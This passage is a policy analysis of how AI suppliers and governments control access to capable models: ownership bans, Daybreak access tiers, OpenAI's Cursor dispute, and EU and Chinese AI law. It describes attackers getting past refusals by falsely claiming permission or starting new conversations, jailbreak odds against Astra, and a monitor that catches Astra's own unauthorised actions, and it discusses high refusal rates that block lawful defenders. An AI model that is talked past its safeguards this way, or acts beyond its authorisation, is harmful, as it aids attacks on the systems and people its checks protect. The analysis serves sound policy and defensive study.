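Rules on investment don't stop a Chinese company from buying access to an American model. To stop such purchases, including those made through subsidiaries elsewhere, Anthropic bans customers that are more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies from unsupported countries such as China. The ban, set out in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), also covers any other company whose ownership puts it under control from such a country.

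Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer. It also worries that subsidiaries could use Claude to train competing models or build products that end up serving the military. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that the companies affected could include ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

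It is hard to tell how the ban applies to a company like Manus. Only shares held by companies count towards the 50% figure, so the founders' personal shares would not. But 50% ownership is only one example of control, and Anthropic could decide that a company with a smaller Chinese stake is still under Chinese control. The ban presumably would not have covered Manus while Meta owned it. It might now, but Manus has not disclosed its new ownership structure.

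"Indirectly" is also ambiguous. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software developer. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company only 36% of the developer. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the developer, so the ban would cover the developer if the test were control at each level. Anthropic does not explain in its notice which method it uses.

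### China's power over a company in Singapore

China's review of foreign investment, by contrast, stops foreigners from acquiring companies that Beijing wants to keep. The office that blocked Meta's purchase of Manus handles national security reviews of such deals. Regulators also investigated whether the sale had broken Chinese laws on exports and technology transfer.

When Meta announced the purchase, it wasn't clear that China could intervene in a sale that technically took place outside its borders. The NDRC cited laws and regulations only in general terms, so its grounds for jurisdiction remain uncertain. It may have relied on the original Beijing company, or on the fact that the founders developed the technology in China.

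Its practical power over the founders was more obvious, since two of them could not leave the country. (Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) reports that both were seen in September at a Manus event in Singapore.) Meta could have kept the shares and the software, but the company would have been worth much less to it without the people who ran it.

Before the order, founders and investors hoped that moving a Chinese startup to Singapore, a tactic known as "Singapore-washing", would keep both governments from interfering. The Manus case makes this tactic much riskier, at least for founders who still travel to China or have family there.

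### What was there to protect?

Even if the most capable part of Manus was an American model, the company had three other valuable things that either government might have worried about losing: its scaffold, the data from its operations, and its staff.

The scaffold is probably the least sensitive of these. Free agent platforms such as OpenClaw and Hermes do much the same job. Meta also seems to have found Manus's software replaceable, since it told employees to move their Manus projects to its own systems while preparing for the split. But by then Meta had owned Manus for about five months, and its engineers could have learned whatever they found useful and would keep that knowledge after the company was returned.

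The data is harder to replace. An agent platform's records, like a relay service's logs, are useful for training models and can contain private material. Manus connects to services such as Gmail and GitHub, so it may have access to a customer's email and code. A security service that could pressure the company might obtain this material even though the data is on Western servers and the model is American.

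*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that, as part of its separation from Meta, Manus deleted data that "certain users" had generated since December 29, the date of Meta's acquisition. Manus said it had to comply with regulations "in specific parts of the world" but did not name them, so it is unclear which government wanted the data deleted or why.

The staff may matter most. Four weeks after the company became independent, they released Manus 2.0, a major new version of the product, and Cue, a separate app that lets people make their own personal agents. They had probably done much of the work while Meta owned the company, but the releases still suggest that they could carry on without Meta.

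Someone who thinks wrappers hold little of value can also point out that Anthropic could have cut Manus off from Claude at any time, and that $75 million does not pay for much AI research. The usual reply, that both governments acted as though Manus mattered, is weaker than it first appears. The Treasury only asked Benchmark a question, after other investors had publicly criticised the deal. Beijing wanted to discourage other founders from leaving, and may also have wanted something to bargain with.

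The price Meta paid is better evidence that Manus had something worth buying, since Meta already had its own models and engineers. The Information reported in June that Manus's revenue had grown to about $500 million a year, five times its level at the time of the purchase. But an adversary would value customers and revenue less than Meta does, and would probably be most interested in the customers' data and the engineers' experience. Manus would add little to what a capable state could already do with a downloaded scaffold.

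### What ownership tests catch and miss

Ownership tests work best against a subsidiary whose Chinese parent is listed in public records. They also take little effort to apply, because a supplier or investor can check ownership without measuring what a product can do or reading its users' requests.

Ownership rules work less well when people and knowledge move separately from shares. In early 2025, when Manus was building an agent in Beijing and Wuhan, the Treasury's proposed definition would probably have covered it. After Manus moved to Singapore, coverage would have depended on who held the shares and where the managers actually worked, though the founders and the product were the same. A test based on the founders' nationality would be harder to escape by moving, but it would also shut out people who had left China for good.

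Ownership can also change after the check. Suppose a customer is 40% Chinese-owned, and Chinese investors buy new shares that make up an eighth of the enlarged company. The old Chinese stake shrinks to 35% and the new shares add 12.5%, for a total of 47.5%. A second round of the same size brings the total to about 54%. A supplier that checked only when the customer signed up would miss the change to majority Chinese ownership.

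A change of ownership can also catch a product's users by surprise. Someone who chose Manus in January 2026 because Meta owned it was, by October, a customer of an independent company whose lead investors were Chinese.

A company cut off from American money may still raise funds elsewhere. Manus's October round was more than six times the size of the one that Benchmark had led. But according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the program is also meant to deny Chinese companies the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment. Chinese investors may not be able to offer the same contacts or reputation abroad. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, but this doesn't include investments that Americans decided not to make.

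Checking who owns a product also doesn't show who uses it. A company that Anthropic refuses to serve could still use Claude by subscribing to an American-owned agent platform that runs on it, unless the platform checks its own customers.

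## Controls that model suppliers place on users and products

A model supplier's checks work best on users who sign up directly, because the supplier may know little about people who use its model through an application built on it. This affects every control, from the first check on a new account to a ban.

### Opening an account

Model suppliers enforce regional blocks mainly by checking a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card, and China's relay market exists largely to supply foreign versions of all three. When someone uses a wrapper, an application built on a supplier's model, the requests reach the supplier from the wrapper's own server. The supplier therefore can't distinguish a user in Shanghai from one in Chicago, and only the wrapper's operator can block the user in Shanghai.

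Identity checks are stricter for customers who want a model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations among the conditions for its Daybreak programme. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes a stolen password useless by itself. The device gives less protection to an API key left in public code, because software uses an API key without logging in. If the customer is a wrapper company, an identity check establishes who runs the company but not who uses its product.

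OpenAI's usage policy bans hacking a system without authorisation from whoever controls it, so a request that is legitimate from a bank's own testers can be forbidden from someone without the bank's permission. The attackers in the recovered logs exploited this by claiming to have permission. OpenAI's direct customers have accepted the policy, but a wrapper's users may never have read it.

Suppliers can require downstream developers, the companies that build products on their models, to pass the rules on to their own users. The developer then has to enforce the rules, and the supplier may hear only about the violations that the developer chooses to report. OpenAI avoided this problem in its terms for trusted access to GPT-5.5 by forbidding customers to resell the access, run it through a proxy, embed it in a product or offer it to outside users. Customers also could not use the same workspace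 to serve their own customers.

OpenAI has since made an exception. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner programme in which approved security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. These partners presumably know their customers better than OpenAI could, but OpenAI has to trust them to turn away those likely to misuse these capabilities.

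### Watching requests and closing accounts

Suppliers can screen the requests they receive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company trains its model to refuse harmful requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to look for signs of misuse, in some cases by reading the model's internal activity. Analysis of past traffic can also lead to a ban.

Refusals and classifiers can work on a single request whichever product it comes from, but linking requests is harder. OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and that it examines more context for high-risk users. This could help against attackers like the Aur0ra gang, who got past refusals by starting a new conversation. But if a wrapper's customers all share one API key, the previous conversation on that key probably belongs to a different customer.

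OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. If one customer's behavior led OpenAI to put a wrapper's account in that group, all of the wrapper's customers could face more refusals. The wrapper can reduce this problem by giving each customer a random label and attaching it to that customer's requests. The supplier can then follow one person's sessions without learning their name, if the wrapper assigns the labels honestly and notices people who open several accounts.

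A separate monitor checks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself, and OpenAI has a further advantage in its own products when this monitor pauses a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing, whereas in a product that uses Astra through the API, the task stops.

Privacy arrangements can limit a supplier's ability to investigate attacks afterward. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, a supplier can screen a request on arrival but doesn't keep its text after answering, so it has no text to search if a victim reports an attack a month later. Developers liked Cursor partly for its zero-data-retention arrangements, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). OpenAI did not include zero retention by default in its trusted access for GPT-5.5.

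Bans have the same limit, since only the wrapper can close an individual user's account.

Companies can make it harder for a banned user to move to another service by sharing information. Anthropic says it shared intelligence about the operations in its September 2026 report with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. When someone uses a model through a wrapper, the supplier can share the wording of requests and the targets' addresses, but it needs the user's name, location and payment details from the wrapper's operator. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

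### Daybreak's levels of access

A supplier that stops its model from helping attackers will also obstruct defenders, because both need to find flaws and test whether they can be exploited. OpenAI therefore uses tiered access, offering vetted users the same or a similar model with fewer restrictions. In August 2026, it divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists who look for new flaws or test systems by attacking them.

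OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Access | Model | Restrictions | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained refusals and external safeguards | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained refusals | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Retrained to refuse less | 95.0% |

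Blue customers do hardly better than the public on this test because OpenAI removes the external safeguards but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Those refusals alone stopped nearly every request. Blue may help much more with routine defensive work, such as analysing malware, which the test was not designed to measure. OpenAI created and ran the test itself, and the test counts how often a model responds, which is weak evidence of how good the responses are.

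GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol were close in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark and at finding new flaws on another. Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and on a harder exploit benchmark under the standard limit on steps. Red customers were therefore gaining permission more than ability, and anyone who could jailbreak the public version of Sol would have had much of the same capability.

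OpenAI can also limit where an agent acts, which matters when a vetted customer makes a mistake or someone steals the account. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two products that work this way. Red Team tests a customer's web applications in isolated environments, and a review system controls which applications the agents can reach. Defense Factory prepares fixes for code in a GitHub repository the customer has connected. That connection shows that the user can open the code, but it is weak evidence that they are responsible for it, since anyone can copy a public repository.

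### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test on recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI ran these tests with Daybreak Blue access, which is for vetted users, so the results don't show what ordinary customers can do with the model.

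OpenAI said it would first open Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the first group.

The value of this arrangement depends on how well the public version resists jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 36% chance of at least one success against Astra (1 − 0.915⁵) and a 93% chance against Sol. Classifiers and bans should stop some attackers before a fifth try, but one who finds a wording that works can reuse it until OpenAI notices.

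With *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced on November 5, OpenAI's tier for specialists began to differ from the public one in capability as well as permissions. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra, its public model, on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If that is right, an attacker can no longer get OpenAI's best cyber capabilities by jailbreaking Astra. But a stolen Daybreak Red account becomes more valuable, which may be why OpenAI added identity and account security requirements at the same time.

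Some evidence suggests that vetted defenders use their access well. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's cyberattack response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software. The manufacturer's fixes then stopped attacks that the team had already observed. In a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. That review also used other companies' models, and neither example shows how much the defenders would have found with ordinary access.

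### Anthropic's finding on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic says in its September 2026 report, which covers cases up to August, that it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It says safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

The finding is what one would expect if the safeguards work. So is the report's one case of misuse involving these models, a distillation campaign in which the safeguards led Z.ai to give up on using Fable.

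However, Anthropic can only report misuse that it detects. If twenty accounts had used these models for hacking and Anthropic had a 10% chance of catching each one, it would have a 12% chance of catching none (0.9²⁰). Requests that resemble ordinary programming would be especially easy to miss, as would an attacker hidden among a wrapper's customers.

Attackers may also have had little need for the strongest models. Opus 4.5 was good enough for the man in the OALABS case. If Fable refused a request, an attacker could return to an older model or use another supplier's. The safeguards would then have stopped the attacker from using Fable for the attack without preventing the attack itself. To estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevented, Anthropic would need to know how many people tried to misuse these models, how many gave up, and what the others used instead.

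The finding is moderate evidence that hackers were not routinely using Fable or Mythos by August 2026. It is much weaker evidence that nobody had misused them, and it can't show that restricting the best models reduced the total number of attacks.

### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

A supplier can also stop serving a whole product without accusing any of its users of wrongdoing. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. The deal made Cursor a sister company of xAI, which makes Grok and competes with OpenAI.

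Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget reported in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) that the admission concerned distillation. OpenAI also mentioned its responsibility for how people would use Astra. It did not mention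 the Aur0ra gang, whose known sessions in Cursor had run on Anthropic's model.

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, answered that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Anthropic, a competing supplier, promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

Even a complete cutoff would have left ways around it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that users could have entered their own OpenAI API key for chat and agent requests, though not for autocomplete or background agents. They could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor. A third possible route, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, was through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. The first two would have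 made the user OpenAI's direct customer, so OpenAI would have known more about who was sending the requests than it did under the Cursor contract.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models. It extended that access on November 12, and the companies announced a new agreement on December 2. The product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

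The security and commercial motives are hard to separate. A supplier of a model as capable as Astra has good reason to worry if it can't trust the company between it and the model's users. But distillation by xAI would mainly hurt OpenAI's business, and OpenAI's Codex competes with Cursor. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses about the reversal, which are that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. Unless the companies publish the new protections, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI got the assurances it had asked for or decided it could do without them.

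Whatever the motive, the dispute shows the risk of building a product on another company's model. OpenAI could have cut off every Cursor user from its models because of who had bought Cursor. Cursor was well placed to survive this because it offered several models and relied on OpenAI for little of its traffic. A wrapper that depends on one supplier would have had far less room to negotiate.

### Lawful users who lose access

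Security professionals complain that these controls interfere with their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Some blocking of lawful users is unavoidable when attackers are rare. Suppose a million people ask a model about security, a thousand of them are attackers, and a filter stops 95% of the attackers and 2% of everyone else. The filter would stop 950 attackers and 19,980 lawful users, so about 95% of the people it stopped would be lawful users. A better filter would help, and so would vetting, because approved defenders would no longer have to pass the same filter.

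OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. The credits help defenders who can't afford the service, but they must still pass the vetting. When OpenAI reviewed applications for GPT-5.5 access, it considered an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. A large security company can show this ability more easily than a hospital's only technician, who may need the help more.

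### Attackers who go elsewhere

Attackers can respond to a restriction by changing suppliers, buying from a relay or downloading an open-weight model. Relays threaten tiered access less than they threaten regional blocks, because a relay with ordinary accounts can sell only the restricted version of Astra. To sell fuller access, it would need an approved account, and OpenAI could trace the misuse to whoever it had vetted.

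Open-weight models are the greater problem. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run such models with the safeguards removed. But the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by roughly half a year in cybersecurity, so restricting a new model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have something similar. OpenAI uses much the same argument to justify Daybreak. The argument holds only if enough defenders can use the restricted model during those months, and the researchers complain that Blue doesn't let them do enough.

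### Monitoring and confidentiality

A security team's requests are unusually sensitive because they may describe a client's network and its unfixed flaws. A supplier that stores them becomes an attractive target for thieves and for governments that can demand the records. The supplier could screen each request and then delete it, but it could not then recognise a pattern that emerges over several weeks.

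OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their usage data used for training, but a supplier that doesn't train on a record can still keep it for investigators. The risk of keeping such records may be acceptable for a vetted specialist who asks for dangerous capabilities and knows the conditions. Storing everyone's requests for the same purpose is harder to justify, since most people gain nothing from it.

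### A private company's choice of customers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, determines what safeguards a model needs. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the framework doesn't govern who gets to use the model. OpenAI decides that itself, and it said that buying its GPT-5.5 cyber model would not be enough to guarantee access. It has given its cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. No public body has to approve these choices, although they affect which countries can defend themselves with the best available tools.

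OpenAI can reply that it knows the model best, can act within hours and would take much of the blame for a disaster. A defender it turns away can also try Anthropic or another supplier, much as Cursor's users could have kept using Claude. But an attacker whom only one company has recognised can switch suppliers too.

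## European and Chinese law on AI services

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves whom to serve and what to block. The European Union and China also set legal conditions for companies that offer AI products. Officials can enforce both sets of rules only against companies they can find and then inspect, fine or close, so the rules affect an adversary mainly through the companies whose products it uses.

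### Models and systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many different tasks and be built into other products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts any model that took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train and that can generate language, or images or video from text. An AI system is what people use. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, defines a system as software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. Under these definitions, GPT-6 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT and Codex are systems.

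The EU AI Act places its heaviest model duties on suppliers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took at least 10²⁵ operations. These suppliers must test their models, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Most large suppliers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also calls for testing models equipped with tools and scaffolding.

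For systems, the duties depend mainly on the intended use.

### A coding agent from a small firm

Suppose a ten-person company in Lisbon buys API access to an American supplier's model, builds a scaffold around it, and sells the result under its own name as a coding agent. Under the EU AI Act, the company is the provider of an AI system. It would still be one if it gave the agent away, or if it were based in Texas and sold to customers in Portugal.

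The American supplier keeps the duties for the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes an exception for suppliers that explicitly exclude the EU market. If the Lisbon company built a product on such a supplier's model and sold it in the EU anyway, it would probably take on the model duties itself.

The company has few duties unless its agent counts as high-risk. It must help its staff understand AI, and the agent's users must know they are dealing with a machine. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list that includes employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A capable coding agent could both rank job applicants, which is on the list, and fix payroll software, which is not.

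*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis, describes draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertised its agent as able to do any office job could not avoid the high-risk classification by adding one line to its terms.

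If the agent is high-risk, the Lisbon company must manage the agent's risks throughout its life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and protect the agent against tampering. A customer who changes the agent's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as provider. The company must then give that customer documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.

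A Portuguese authority would supervise the company. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. Claude Code fits that description. Grok Build, formerly Cursor, is harder to classify because it belongs to the same group as xAI but also runs OpenAI's models.

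### When fine-tuning brings model duties

The Lisbon company might instead download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original.

Many developers don't know how much computation was used to train the original model. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, they should then use a threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

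Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. If the company fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, it would use 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × 30 billion × 100 million). The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², more than 1,800 times as much.

The high threshold spares small firms obligations they could hardly meet, but training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take very little compute, and running an unchanged model many times to get better results requires no training.

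According to Freshfields, the underlying test is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission assumes such a change at the one-third threshold. A regulator might therefore argue that removing a model's safeguards is a significant change, however little computation it took. But someone who sells an "uncensored" model could cite the Commission's statement that the duties arise specifically above one-third.

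### What the company's customers owe

An accountancy firm that uses the agent at work is a deployer, which the Act defines as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition excludes people who use the agent for a hobby. Deployers of an ordinary coding agent must support their staff's understanding of AI, avoid the banned uses, and disclose certain facts, such as that a video is a deepfake.

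Deployers of a high-risk system must also follow its instructions for use, assign people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs (Wang, 2026, *Final Authority in AI Governance*). Public bodies and some private deployers must assess its effect on fundamental rights as well.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties too light, because a deployer may have more control over an agent than anyone else. The accountancy firm decides whether the agent can read one folder or the whole server, and whether it can send email. Stricter duties could prevent accidents and make the agent harder for outsiders to hijack. They would do little to stop an attacker who sets up an agent, because the attacker chooses its permissions.

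### Banned uses

The original Act bans eight practices, including social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, building facial recognition databases from untargeted scraping, and inferring emotions at work or school. Hacking is not among them, though other laws already make it a crime. The ban on purposefully deceptive AI that leads people into significantly harmful decisions could cover some frauds, such as the fake dating apps that Anthropic found.

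Two more bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. Lawmakers were responding to the spread of "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear nude.

A provider breaks either ban by offering a system intended to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it from doing so. The European Parliament and Council of the EU list refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples of such steps. If the Lisbon company added an image generator to its website-design agent,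 it would need safeguards against customers using it to make fake nude images of a colleague.

Users break the bans only if they intend to make the material, including by getting around a lawful product's safeguards. The ban on intimate imagery doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, or edits that leave the amount of exposure and the sexual activity unchanged. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, which strongly encourages large companies to comply and anonymous sellers to keep their identities hidden.

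### What the AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by a private contractor. A phone surveillance platform like the one a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service would be exempt if a European intelligence service used it only for national security. It would not be exempt if a police force used it in ordinary investigations.

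Systems and models built solely for scientific research are also exempt, and so is most testing before release. Systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules. This last exemption would usually apply to free and open-source agent platforms for penetration testing.

### The dates now in force

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book-length preprint, sets out most of the resulting timetable.

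| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models (August 2027 for older models) |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI content from systems already on the market |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses (originally August 2, 2026) |
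| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

Even if the Lisbon company's agent is high-risk because customers use it for hiring, the company has until December 2027 to meet the main requirements.

### Do agents fall between the categories?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents undermine the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks are fairly stable, and that separate people are responsible for the model, the product and its use. An agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives later, which the model supplier cannot fully foresee. The company that builds the agent relies on what the supplier tells it about the model. The Act requires suppliers to give such companies a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limits, but does not specify how much detail this requires.

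Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they argue that its duties fit agents badly, especially the duties meant to prevent deliberate misuse, which fall mostly on the suppliers of the most capable models. The code of practice includes filters and refusals, which work best when a single request is plainly harmful. They work less well when an agent combines many innocuous steps, a pattern consistent with the recovered attack logs. Gardhouse and colleagues are more hopeful about restricting access and releasing models in stages, but those measures give a supplier no control over what people build once they have access.

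Darapaneni and colleagues also identify a gap that arises when a customer connects the Lisbon company's agent to a second company's agent and a third company's payment software. Each product may have a provider, but nobody is the provider of the combination. No article covers how one system may delegate authority to another.

Their comparison of six regimes, published in October 2026, tries to measure such gaps. They divided the workings of an AI system into eight layers: source data, retrieval, model, output, memory, agent, action and feedback. They then read each regime's rules against an imagined medical product that examines chest X-rays and can order a test without asking a doctor. Each layer got a score:

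- 0 if no provision reaches the layer
- 1 if a provision reaches it only indirectly, or the guidance is voluntary
- 2 if a general duty reaches it
- 3 if there is a specific, enforceable duty for that layer

At the agent layer, the EU, China, India and the United States all scored zero. The other two regimes, an American risk management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, are voluntary and scored 1 each. The average for this layer was 0.3, compared with 2.3 for both the source data and model layers.

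The researchers acknowledge that the scores reflect their own reading of the rules, and they give a reason for each one so that readers can disagree. Some of the zeros look doubtful. The American framework scored 1 because it mentions agents, but a Chinese safety framework that lists agents as a risk scored 0. The EU's code of practice also scored 0, although it is voluntary guidance that calls for suppliers to test models inside agents, which seems to meet the definition of a 1. If both scores were changed to 1, only two of the six regimes would score 0.

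Darapaneni and colleagues' finding on delegation is more reliable than the count. They found no binding rule in any of the six regimes on what authority a person may delegate to an agent, or on how one agent may pass authority to another. This may be the less important gap where adversaries are concerned, because a ransomware gang would ignore limits on delegation, though such limits would help a hospital whose agent orders the wrong test.

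### China's filing system

China has no general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has issued rules for each kind of product as it appeared. Darapaneni and colleagues list provisions on recommendation algorithms (2022), on synthetic likenesses and generative AI services (both 2023), and on labels for AI-generated content (2025).

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, are the rules most relevant to applications. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. It must also use lawful training data and keep the output consistent with "core socialist values".

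A company that builds its product on an already filed model can use a lighter procedure and register the product with the CAC's local office. A Shanghai counterpart of the Lisbon company would probably take this route. As in the EU, the maker of the model has most of the obligations. But the Shanghai company would appear in a government register before its first sale, while the Lisbon company can start selling an ordinary coding agent without telling any authority.

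Registration also links a product to the model it runs on. Researchers had to infer that link for criminal chatbots from writing style and network traffic, though their sellers would not have registered them anyway.

Separate rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. A South China Morning Post report that month, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, suggests that large companies removed features before the deadline. A plain coding agent is probably not human-like enough for these rules to apply.

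Darapaneni and colleagues gave China the top score for control of output because it has specific, enforced rules on labelling generated material. They also observe that these rules mainly help the state control content and leave individuals with little recourse. Labels help honest platforms recognise generated material, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to remove them.

### What the Chinese rules leave out

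Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore run a model for its own staff without filing it under these rules.

The same limit excludes much of the state's use of AI. The office that used Claude to investigate religious communities was not offering the public a service, and neither is a military unit that runs DeepSeek on an isolated network. The limit also excludes exports. Z.ai has to follow the Interim Measures when it runs a chatbot for users in Beijing, but they don't govern what a foreigner does with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

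The effect of the rules also depends on how interested the government is in enforcing them. A relay that sells Claude to the public in China presumably breaks them, yet relays operate openly, and officials have mostly just warned the relays' customers.

### Which duties would have affected an attacker?

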